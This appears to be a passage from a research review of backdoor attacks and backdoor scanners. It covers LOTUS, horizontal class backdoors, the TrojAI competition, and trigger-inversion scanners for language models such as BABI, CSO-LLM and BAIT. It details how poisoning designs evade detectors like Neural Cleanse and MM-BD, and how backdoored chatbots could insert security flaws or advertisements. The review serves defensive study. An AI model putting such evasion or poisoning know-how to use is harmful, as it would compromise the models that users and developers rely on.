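| Training method | Right trigger | One wrong trigger | Several triggers | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 98.8% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 5.34 |
| Cover samples with one wrong trigger | 94.2% | 19.0% | 73.9% | 2.16 |
| Trigger focusing | 91.4% | 14.2% | 0.02% | 1.16 |

The percentages are the shares of source-class images that received the target label. The network was trained on images with at most two triggers, yet it also rejected combinations of three and four.

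The paper also gives an average of 3.0% for everything except the right trigger. This average makes the partitions look better separated than they are, because eleven of the fourteen wrong choices for each partition are combinations of triggers, which hardly ever work. A single wrong trigger works about one time in seven, so putting one of the triggers on the whole class would flip about a third of the images, not a quarter. That is still far below what a pair search requires.

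### How well the attack works

Across 12 combinations of dataset, network and partitioning method, the right trigger worked 89.0% to 96.5% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. The attack remained effective with as many as 16 partitions.

Leakage to other classes was higher than in TaCT. When Cheng and colleagues put the triggers on images of other classes that fell into the matching partition, 11% to 20% received the target label, compared with less than 5% for TaCT with enough cover samples.

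The attacker also needs many source images. On CIFAR-10, cutting the number per partition from 1,000 to 100 lowered the attack's success rate from 93.9% to 81.1% and the model's accuracy from 94.7% to 92.0%.

A buyer who retrains the model weakens the LOTUS backdoor without removing it. Fine-tuning on 5% of the training data cut LOTUS's success rate from 93.8% to 46.9%, while the success rate of the ordinary BadNets attack fell from 100% to 1.7%. Three other repair methods left LOTUS with success rates of 35% to 45%.

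### Four scanners with the right source class

Cheng and colleagues gave four scanners a considerable advantage by identifying the true source class for them. Each scanner received 100 clean images of that class and searched for triggers from it to every other label, which is a pair search with the source already fixed.

Neural Cleanse used its usual mask and pattern. Pixel, the scanner from *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, is designed to minimise the number of changed pixels instead of the sum of a mask. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes what appears to be the same method under the name DualTanh. It represents the trigger with two tanh functions, one for increases in a pixel's value and one for decreases. These S-shaped curves flatten out at both ends, which helps to approximate a count of changed pixels. Gradient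 methods couldn't optimise that count directly.

ABS starts from suspicious neurons. FeatureRE, the scanner introduced in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), searches for a change to the image and a pattern inside the network at the same time. If $a$ is the list of internal feature values for a triggered image, FeatureRE looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ such that

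$$m \odot a = m \odot p$$

The features selected by the mask should take nearly the same values in every triggered image, whatever the image shows. The trigger can then vary from image to image. FeatureRE also limits the size of the mask and repeats the search for each label.

All four scanners missed LOTUS. The comparison included seven other attacks, which Cheng and colleagues also restricted to one source class. Neural Cleanse, Pixel and ABS detected five of them, including BadNets, but missed WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and an attack that generates a different trigger for each input. FeatureRE detected both. Cheng and colleagues attribute FeatureRE's failure on LOTUS to the partitions and trigger focusing, which keep the triggered images from sharing one simple pattern of features.

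The comparison between scanners covers only one pair of classes on one type of network and does not report the false alarm rate on clean models. The comparison between training methods is better evidence for the explanation. Neural Cleanse's index fell from 5.34 to 1.16 as the triggers became more closely tied to their partitions, although the right trigger still worked more than 90% of the time.

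LOTUS also has a universal version, for which Cheng and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five partitions of two classes each. Neural Cleanse gave that model an anomaly index of 1.61 and didn't flag it. A pair search should be more likely to detect this backdoor, because each trigger works on two whole classes, but they didn't try one.

### What the defender could gain by splitting the class

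If the defender knew the partitions, Neural Cleanse would work again. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 model with four partitions, grouping the images in several ways. The defender knew the source class in every test, and also knew the number of partitions in the tests that used clustering.

| Grouping | Best overlap with a true partition | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|
| True partitions | 100% | 2.59, 1.99, 2.37, 2.84 |
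| K-means on the images | 47% | 1.18, 0.86, 0.69, 0.83 |
| K-means on internal representations | 67% | 1.36, 0.70, 1.39, 0.91 |
| Equal halves of two partitions | 50% | 1.32, 0.82 |
| Equal shares of all four | 25% | 1.04 |

With the true partitions, three of the four searches exceeded the threshold of 2 and the fourth just missed it. None of the guessed or mixed groups came close. The hard part is therefore finding the right images to search, not inverting the trigger once the scanner has them.

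Trying every grouping is hopeless. There are about $7 \times 10^{55}$ ways to divide 100 images into four groups of 25. However, a scanner needs only one group that comes entirely from one partition, and it could look for such a group by drawing small samples. If $m$ images come at random from $k$ equal partitions, the chance that all of them belong to the same one is about

$$k^{-(m-1)}$$

With four partitions, a random group of ten images has a 1 in 262,144 chance of being pure, meaning that all ten come from the same partition. UMD took 12 seconds per pair of classes on CIFAR-10. At that speed, trying 262,144 groups would take 36 days for one pair and nine years for all 90 pairs. Groups of five images would reduce the total to about three days, because one group in 256 would be pure. With 16 partitions, only one group of five in 65,536 would be pure.

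Another problem is that a few images are easy to flip together, so clean pairs would also produce small triggers. The scanner could check each trigger by putting it on the rest of the source class. A trigger that belongs to a partition should flip about a quarter of those images, while one that just happens to work on a group of five should usually flip far fewer. These are calculations and suggestions, not experimental results.

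Clustering could considerably improve the chance of finding the attacker's trigger. In the group with 67% overlap, that trigger would flip roughly 66% of the images, judging by the rates measured for right and wrong triggers. A search that requires 99% would rule it out, but one that requires 60% could find it. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a lower requirement, and it might not help, because it would also make the triggers of clean pairs smaller.

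A defender could also imitate the attacker more closely than in the K-means tests, where the defender grouped the images directly and never trained a surrogate. LOTUS worked with representations from three publicly available networks, so a defender could repeat the whole procedure with each. The partitions might still differ from the attacker's, since the clustering method and its starting point affect the result. Partitions based on visible attributes would be easier to guess. For the bird model, the defender could sort the pictures by kind of bird and search each kind separately.

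L-RED gives more weight to classes that flip easily. A scanner could apply the same formula to individual images, which would avoid guessing the groups in advance. If a trigger flips exactly a quarter of the images, repeated updates would raise their combined weight from 25% to nearly 100%. If it flips only one of six or more equal partitions, the weight would stall, as it does for a single source class out of nine. This calculation assumes the search has already found the trigger. In a clean pair, the method would also favour whichever images are easiest to flip, so it would need testing on clean models.

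### The horizontal class backdoor

LOTUS divides one class, whereas Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, make the trigger work only on images with an ordinary feature that appears across many classes, such as a smile or rain. In their example, a face-recognition model mistakes anyone in sunglasses for the administrator, but only if the person is smiling. They call the smile an innocuous feature because it has nothing to do with who the person is.

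The backdoor is "horizontal" because its condition cuts across the classes. The following table shows the label of an image that carries the trigger:

| Backdoor | Source class, feature present | Source class, feature absent | Other class, feature present | Other class, feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | target | target | target | target |
| Source-specific | target | target | correct | correct |
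| Horizontal | target | correct | target | correct |
| Horizontal and source-specific | target | correct | correct | correct |

The horizontal backdoor works the same way on source classes and other classes. Its source-specific version works only on images that have both the trigger and the feature and belong to a source class.

To build the attack, Ma and colleagues put the trigger on smiling faces and change their labels to the target. They also put it on faces without a smile and keep the correct labels. These unsmiling faces are cover samples, chosen by feature rather than by class. The network learns from ordinary smiling faces in the training set that a smile alone should not change the label.

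An attacker can do this by supplying poisoned data alone. An attacker who also controls the training can add loss terms that enforce each part of the condition. The table compares both cases. "Without feature" shows how often triggered images that lack the feature still receive the target label.

| Dataset and feature | Data only: success | Data only: without feature | Training control: success | Training control: without feature |
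|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white digit on black | 99.2% | 0.3% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| GTSRB, rain | 98.9% | 1.1% | 99.2% | 0.6% |
| CelebA faces, smile | 92.6% | 9.6% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| CelebA faces, open mouth | 93.8% | 8.2% | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| CelebA faces, eyeglasses | 98.4% | 5.6% | 97.9% | 1.2% |

The feature also has some effect without the trigger. In the data-only attack with eyeglasses, the model assigned the target label to 7.5% of people with glasses but no trigger, which somebody might notice.

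These attacks used a lot of poisoned data, 12% of the training set for traffic signs and 15% for the other datasets. Half of it was cover samples. On traffic signs, poisoning 4% of the training set still gave a success rate of up to 92%. With 1%, the success rate fell to 72.4%, and the trigger worked on 21.5% of images without rain. With 3% poisoned data, CASSOCK's transparency method also raised the success rate from 85.6% to 93.7%, with almost no change in the rate on images without rain.

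The network must be able to recognise the feature. In a skin-diagnosis task, Ma and colleagues used a patient age under 55 as the feature, and the trigger worked only 75.9% of the time. Adding a second output that learned to classify age raised this to 90.8%, but this requires control over training.

### Neural Cleanse and other defences

The attacker's trigger can change the model's prediction only on images that have a particular feature, but a per-label scan uses images with and without that feature. Restricting the search to one class doesn't solve this, because a single class also contains both kinds of image.

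Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored models. In ten, the trigger worked only on traffic signs with rain, and in the other ten, it worked only on faces with eyeglasses. They repeated each scan 20 times with 20% of the test data, which included some images with rain or eyeglasses. The scanner never detected the backdoor, although the trigger was only a small white square. The average anomaly index was between 1.55 and 1.72.

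The test doesn't show how much of this failure comes from the horizontal condition, because it includes no universal backdoor on the same networks for comparison, and Qiu and colleagues had already found that Neural Cleanse often fails on universal backdoors in larger networks. The explanation is plausible, but LOTUS has the better-controlled experiment.

Of the defences tested, MOTH is the closest to a pair search. It inverts triggers between pairs of classes and retrains the model to resist them. On MNIST, the backdoor still worked at least 94.7% of the time after retraining. MOTH removed the backdoor completely from traffic-sign models whose attacker had controlled training, but their accuracy fell to 47.4%. On faces, it cut the attack's success rate to about 50% and lowered the model's accuracy by around 11 to 12 points.

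ABS missed the backdoor as well. SCAn detected 38% of the poisoned traffic-sign datasets, 28% of the face datasets and 10% of the MNIST datasets. Ma and colleagues point out that SCAn treats a smile or an open mouth as variation that all classes share. The backdoor's activation depends partly on this variation, so separating a person's identity from their expression no longer works as intended.

MM-BD came closest to detecting the attack. It measures how far each label's score can rise above the others, without searching for a trigger, and flags a label with an unusually large margin. In the first test on traffic signs, with ten models per scenario, it missed three backdoored models, which had somewhat lower attack success rates of around 92%. Ma and colleagues then trained ten new models with a success rate of around 90%, and MM-BD detected none of them. The attacker could therefore avoid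 detection by accepting a slightly lower success rate.

### Searching one feature at a time

A horizontal backdoor may be easier to search for than LOTUS, because people can often name the feature. The CelebA dataset has labels for attributes such as smiles and eyeglasses. Ma and colleagues used software to add rain to their traffic-sign images, and a defender could do the same to every clean image. The trigger should then work on nearly all images of every class, so an ordinary per-label scan might find it.

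This would take one scan for each candidate feature. On traffic signs, 50 candidates would require 2,150 searches, somewhat more than the 1,806 needed to search every pair once. For the source-specific version, the scanner would have to search every pair for every feature, a total of 90,300 searches. In Ma and colleagues' tests, that version worked more than 85% of the time even with very few source classes.

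Their experiments include neither of these scans. An attacker could also pick a feature that isn't on the defender's list, or require two features together. The results for age suggest that subtle features are harder to teach, but a feature can be unusual without being subtle.

### Replies since publication

In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) present HTell, a detector that uses no images and so avoids the problem of grouping them. It feeds random numbers directly into the model's head, the last part of the network, which turns features into scores. Yu and colleagues argue that backdoor training tends to enlarge or distort the region of feature space that leads to the target label. If so, random inputs should favour that label unusually strongly, whatever the trigger looks like.

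HTell detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and flagged 2.11% of more than 700 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The backdoored models covered 21 types of attack, including LOTUS. If each type had the same number of models, HTell missed at most about a fifth of the LOTUS models. However, Yu and colleagues list attacks from all classes to one target, all-to-all attacks and clean-label attacks (which leave the labels of poisoned images unchanged), but no setting with a single source class, so they may have tested LOTUS in a universal form. A trigger that works on only some images of one class could change the head less than a universal trigger does.

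*Isolate Trigger* reports that its scanner detects the horizontal class backdoor. Shang Wang and Anmin Fu worked on both the scanner and that attack. The scanner's first stage treats each image separately, so it doesn't need to find one change that works on the whole class. This should help with partitioned backdoors too, but LOTUS isn't among the six attacks in the evaluation. The scanner depends on counting which labels the images of a class end up with. If only a few of the defender's images show rain, few can reveal the backdoor, and the triggers that the scanner also finds in clean models could outnumber them.

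## The TrojAI tests and scanners for language models

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their scanners on models they had trained themselves. In the TrojAI competition, where K-Arm came first or second in the first four rounds, one group built the models and other groups tried to find the backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the IARPA programme behind the competition, counts 19,264 trained models, about half of them backdoored. The rounds began with image classifiers and ended with large language models.

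### How the rounds worked

NIST, the US standards institute, ran the evaluation. The organisers published a training set of models for each round and kept a test set on NIST's machines. Most rounds also had a hidden holdout set, which showed whether entrants had fitted their scanners to the test set through repeated submissions. Entrants packaged each scanner as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it without network access. The scanner had to return the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

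The first image round had 1,000 training models and 100 test models, while a language-model round in 2024 had 12 of each. The organisers shrank the training sets over time to encourage scanners that need little calibration. A large training set helps considerably. A classifier that the research institute SRI trained to tell real triggers from false ones gained about 10% in accuracy for every tenfold increase in training models.

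Time limits also affected how scanners were designed. Round 10 tested models that locate and label several objects in one picture, and entrants had ten minutes per model. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average, because they had to search over positions in the picture as well as classes. ODSCAN, a scanner from Purdue University, first used a few clean images to pick the most likely source-target pairs, much as K-Arm's pre-screening does. It finished in a few hundred seconds with an AUC of 0.95.

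The organisers first ranked entries by cross-entropy. If a scanner reports probability $p$ for a model, its loss is

$$-\log p \;\text{ if the model is backdoored}, \qquad -\log(1-p) \;\text{ if it is clean}$$

A scanner that reports a probability of 0.5 every time has an average loss of 0.69. To reach the competition's early target of 0.348, it would have to give the correct answer a probability of about 71% every time. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned results in a loss of 2.3 on that model, and 0.999 results in 6.9, so a few confident mistakes can ruin a score. In round 2, Indiana University's entry had an AUC of 0.71, which is better than guessing, but a loss of 6.19, far worse than answering 0.5 throughout. Entrants learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the organisers eventually made AUC the main score because it depends only on how a scanner ranks the models.

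### Which rounds had source classes

Reese and colleagues call universal triggers "global" and source-specific ones "class-conditional". For the early rounds, the organisers pasted a traffic sign onto a street photograph and added a coloured polygon as the trigger. One model could contain up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class.

The TrojAI organisers often added cover samples, which makes TrojAI a useful addition to the tests of L-RED and UMD, where leakage may have helped the scanners. But the description doesn't include leakage rates or the number of models trained with cover samples.

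The K-Arm paper identifies which of the first four rounds had source-specific backdoors. The next table combines this with the AUCs from the final report's summary of trigger inversion results, which has one score per team and round.

| Round | Backdoors | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | universal | 0.91 | – | – |
| 2, August 2020 | both kinds | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
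| 3, December 2020 | both kinds | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 4, February 2021 | source-specific | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

All the backdoors in round 4 were source-specific, so its results need no separate breakdown. Purdue, whose team built K-Arm, did about as well there as in round 1, and SRI had its best result of the three rounds listed. Both teams' scanners could therefore detect source-specific backdoors of this type. The table doesn't show that such backdoors are as easy to find as universal ones, because the organisers also made natural triggers rarer from round 3 onwards, and the teams had more time to improve their scanners.

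The scores for rounds 2 and 3 are harder to interpret. If no model contains both kinds of backdoor, the pooled AUC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUC} = w\,\text{AUC}_{U} + (1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{S}$$

Here $w$ is the share of backdoored models with a universal backdoor, and $\text{AUC}_U$ and $\text{AUC}_S$ are the AUCs for universal and source-specific backdoors, each measured against the same clean models. Suppose a scanner has a pooled AUC of 0.91. If half of the backdoors are universal, its AUC on the source-specific ones could be anything from 0.82 to 1.00. If three quarters are universal, it could be as low as 0.64. A scanner with a high pooled AUC can therefore be mediocre on one kind of backdoor, but it can't fail on both.

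None of these scores measures whether a scanner found the right pair of classes. A scanner that flags a backdoored model because of a natural trigger gets the same credit as one that recovers the attacker's trigger.

### Why one source class leaves less to find

Indiana's team worked out a theoretical reason why some backdoors are harder to detect. They compared the distribution of inputs and labels in the ordinary task with the distribution the backdoored model has learned. They defined the distance between the two as the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions assign to the same set of labelled inputs.

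Let $\Pr(B)$ be the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work, and let $\beta$ express how heavily the backdoored model's distribution weights the triggered versions of those inputs. If triggered inputs practically never occur in the ordinary task, the team's upper and lower bounds nearly coincide, and the distance is approximately

$$d \approx \frac{\beta\,\Pr(B)}{1+\beta\,\Pr(B)}$$

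With 43 equally common traffic signs and $\beta = 1$, a universal backdoor has a distance of about 0.49. A backdoor with one source class has a distance of only 0.02, so a scanner that looks at all classes together has much less to detect.

But if the scanner uses only images from the source class, the trigger works on all of them, so $\Pr(B)$ is 1 and the distance returns to 0.5. By this measure, searching the right pair of source and target classes restores the distance lost when searching over all classes. This fits Purdue's steady results, although a formula about distributions can't be used to predict how well a particular optimisation will work.

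### How well trigger inversion did

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. Their results cover 17 rounds. The table gives the best AUC in each, in chronological order within each kind of task:

| Task | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.86 |
| Text analysis | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
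| Object detection | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.99, 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1.00 |

The text tasks included judging the sentiment of a review, finding names, and answering questions. The reinforcement learning models were agents that moved through simple simulated worlds.

The conclusion is less precise than it looks because Reese and colleagues set no minimum score for "acceptable" and some of the methods don't recover a trigger. For example, SRI's method for the reinforcement-learning agents measures how strongly each part of an observation affects the agent's choices and trains a classifier on those measurements.

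The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, random guessing would rank all of them correctly once in 924 tries, so the score is unlikely to be luck. But these backdoors were unusually easy to find. The organisers had trained the models to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, and the models memorised the phrases too. Given the word "mercury", for example, a model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". For a later round, the organisers trained models to answer the question correctly and then add an advertisement, worded differently each time.

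Reese and colleagues name several limits of trigger inversion. It assumes the trigger is consistent and small in the model's internal features, and it needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. It can also fail when several triggers lead to the same label, as in LOTUS, or when the trigger resembles ordinary data, as in the version of CASSOCK that uses target-class content.

The teams therefore recommend combining trigger inversion with other methods. The main alternative is weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running inputs through the model. It is fast once the detector is trained, but it usually needs a collection of clean and backdoored models to train on and becomes less reliable on large networks. One of the teams suggested using weight analysis to screen models, then confirming suspicious ones by trigger inversion.

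Weight analysis may also have trouble with source-specific backdoors. A method from the University of California San Diego adds up the weights that lead to each label in the network's last layer and looks for one unusually large sum. A universal backdoor should produce such a sum because the network must assign the target label to images with the features of any class. With a source-specific backdoor, the network has to do this only for images with the features of the source classes, so the target label's sum should stand out less. The report presents this method for universal backdoors only.

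Reese and colleagues also recommend that organisations using AI models check where data and models come from, filter inputs and monitor the model's behaviour after deployment. They found no way to remove a backdoor with certainty.

### Source classes in text

A text classifier has a fixed list of labels, like an image classifier, so the same definition of a source class applies. For example, in a model that sorts questions by topic, a source-specific trigger phrase might make the model label only sports questions as "politics", and the cover samples could be health questions that contain the phrase.

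With only two labels, there is no difference between a source-specific backdoor and one that affects every class other than the target. If a trigger turns negative reviews into positive ones, "negative" is both its only source class and the only non-target class. Tests on such models therefore can't show how well a scanner detects a trigger that affects only some of the non-target classes.

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images because words, unlike colours, can't change gradually. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion sequences of three. PICCOLO, Purdue's scanner for the TrojAI text rounds, replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gradient methods can adjust gradually. Its AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

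### Inverting Trojans in LLMs: building a phrase token by token

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, propose a scanner called BABI that searches through actual tokens. It is for language models used as classifiers, and the defender needs a few clean texts for each label. For a candidate trigger $z$ and target label $t$, BABI computes

$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{s\ne t}\sum_{x\in D_s}\Big(p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\Big)$$

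Here $D_s$ contains the clean texts with label $s$, $D_{-t}$ contains the texts with labels other than $t$, and $p(s\mid x,z)$ is the probability the model gives label $s$ when the trigger is added to text $x$. $M_t$ is close to 1 if the model stays confident in the correct labels and close to −1 if the trigger makes it confident in the target.

This score alone would favour words that naturally suggest the target class. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review makes any model more likely to call it positive, with or without a backdoor. Such words are the text version of natural triggers. BABI first removes the most obvious ones, which the original language model, before fine-tuning for the task, gives a high probability of being positive or negative. It then penalises the remaining candidates according to how closely their internal representations resemble those of clean texts from the target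 class.

The search scores every remaining token and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding a second token to each of these, in every order, keeps the best 20 results, and does the same with a third token. BABI takes the five best phrases for each label and compares how many texts they flip and the model's confidence in the wrong answers. It flags a label if both values are unusually high.

The test used ten small models that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Five were clean, and five had a backdoor triggered by "Tell me seriously." BABI's two measures separated the five true targets from the other 15 combinations of model and label. The paper shows this separation in a plot of the same results but doesn't test a threshold fixed in advance. The paper lists three-token results for only two models, and the full trigger ranked first in one and second in the other.

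### CSO-LLM: penalising the natural direction

The same group's *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the scanner handles natural words. The group first showed how much those words interfere with the search by ranking about 30,000 tokens by $M_t$ in one backdoored model. "Seriously" came 830th, behind words such as "effective" and "infectious". Removing every word that the model considers positive would not have solved this, because it would also have removed "seriously", which the model was at least 98% sure was positive.

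They therefore look at what a candidate does to the text's internal representation $\phi$. The penalty averages the following quantity over pairs of a non-target text $x$ and a target text $x'$:

$$\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\;\; \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

The penalty depends on the cosine between the direction in which the trigger moves a text and the direction towards a genuine member of the target class. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and negative if they point in opposing directions. "Magnificent" moves a bad review towards good reviews, so it gets a high penalty. "Tell me seriously" changes the model's answer without making the text look more like a good review. With this penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to second in the ranking.

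*CSO-LLM* has two versions of the search. The discrete version adds tokens one at a time, as BABI does. The continuous version instead adds the vectors that represent tokens inside the model and adjusts them by gradient descent. It is much faster but doesn't recover a readable phrase. On a small two-label model, it took 20 minutes, while the discrete version took 1,400.

Both versions then compare the labels. If there are five or more, they estimate how far the most extreme label would normally lead the others and test whether its actual lead is larger. This test is much like the 2019 pair detector's, but it uses one value per label. If there are fewer than five labels, both versions use a fixed threshold. The defender chooses the strength of the penalty by making copies of the suspect model and planting a known backdoor in some of them.

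The most relevant test used a four-billion-parameter model that sorted questions into seven topics. It included ten backdoored models for each of four attacks, and a detection counted only if the scanner identified the correct target.

| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, discrete | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM, continuous | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
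| Same search without the penalty | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |

The row without the penalty shows that natural words can completely mislead a search. PICCOLO did surprisingly poorly given its TrojAI scores. It did better on small sentiment models, detecting 54 of 80 backdoored models with no false alarms. Li and colleagues had to adapt PICCOLO to their models and shortened the trigger it looks for, so the comparison may understate what it can do.

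An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that naturally suggests the target. The discrete version still found "magnificent" in all ten models, but both versions missed "fabulous magnificent" every time. Such a trigger makes the backdoor less precise, because other positive words, such as "excellent", also worked as triggers, with a median success rate of 42%.

### Neither paper tested a single source class among several

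The seven-topic models had universal backdoors, and all the other tests of a single source class used sentiment models with two labels. So neither *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* nor *CSO-LLM* tested a trigger that works on one class but not on the other non-target classes. *CSO-LLM* says in a footnote that a simple change to its score would cover one source-target pair, but it doesn't report testing that change.

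The formula shows why the change would matter. With seven labels, equally many clean texts per label and a model that is always certain, $M_t$ is 1 without a trigger. A universal trigger lowers it to −1, but a trigger that works on only one of the six other classes lowers it to 0.67. An ordinary word that raises the target's probability from 0 to 20% on every text would score 0.6 and rank ahead of the real trigger. The penalty might correct that, but this is untested. If the scanner averaged only over texts from the source class, the real trigger would score −1, the same as a universal trigger.

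### When there is no list of labels

A chatbot writes free text, so a scanner has no list of targets to compare and no source classes to choose from. "Source" then has to mean the kind of request or situation in which the trigger works, such as a topic, a task like writing code, or a context like the instructions a company gives its chatbot. A trigger phrase might make the chatbot insert a security flaw only when the user asks for a login page. The defender would have to guess both the phrase and the kind of request, much like guessing the feature in a horizontal class backdoor.

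BAIT, the Purdue scanner that won the TrojAI language-model round, searches for the attacker's target text rather than the trigger. It takes ordinary prompts, appends a possible first token of the reply and checks whether the model continues with the same text nearly every time. A backdoored model often does so even without the trigger, because training has strongly linked the words of the target text. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT in tests on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and target together.

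Some of those models had a composite backdoor, which activates only when one phrase appears in the chatbot's standing instructions and another in the user's message. They were trained to ignore either phrase alone, which is the same idea as cover samples. This is closer to a restriction by context than anything in the two papers by Li and colleagues, but the condition is still a fixed phrase, not a topic or task.

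BAIT might also find a backdoor limited to one topic if the model has memorised the target text so thoroughly that it completes the text on any topic. But if the model completes it only on that topic, and one prompt in ten is about the topic, the average probability would be around 0.1, far below BAIT's threshold of 0.9. If a backdoor adds a differently worded advertisement to each answer, BAIT has no fixed text to recover.
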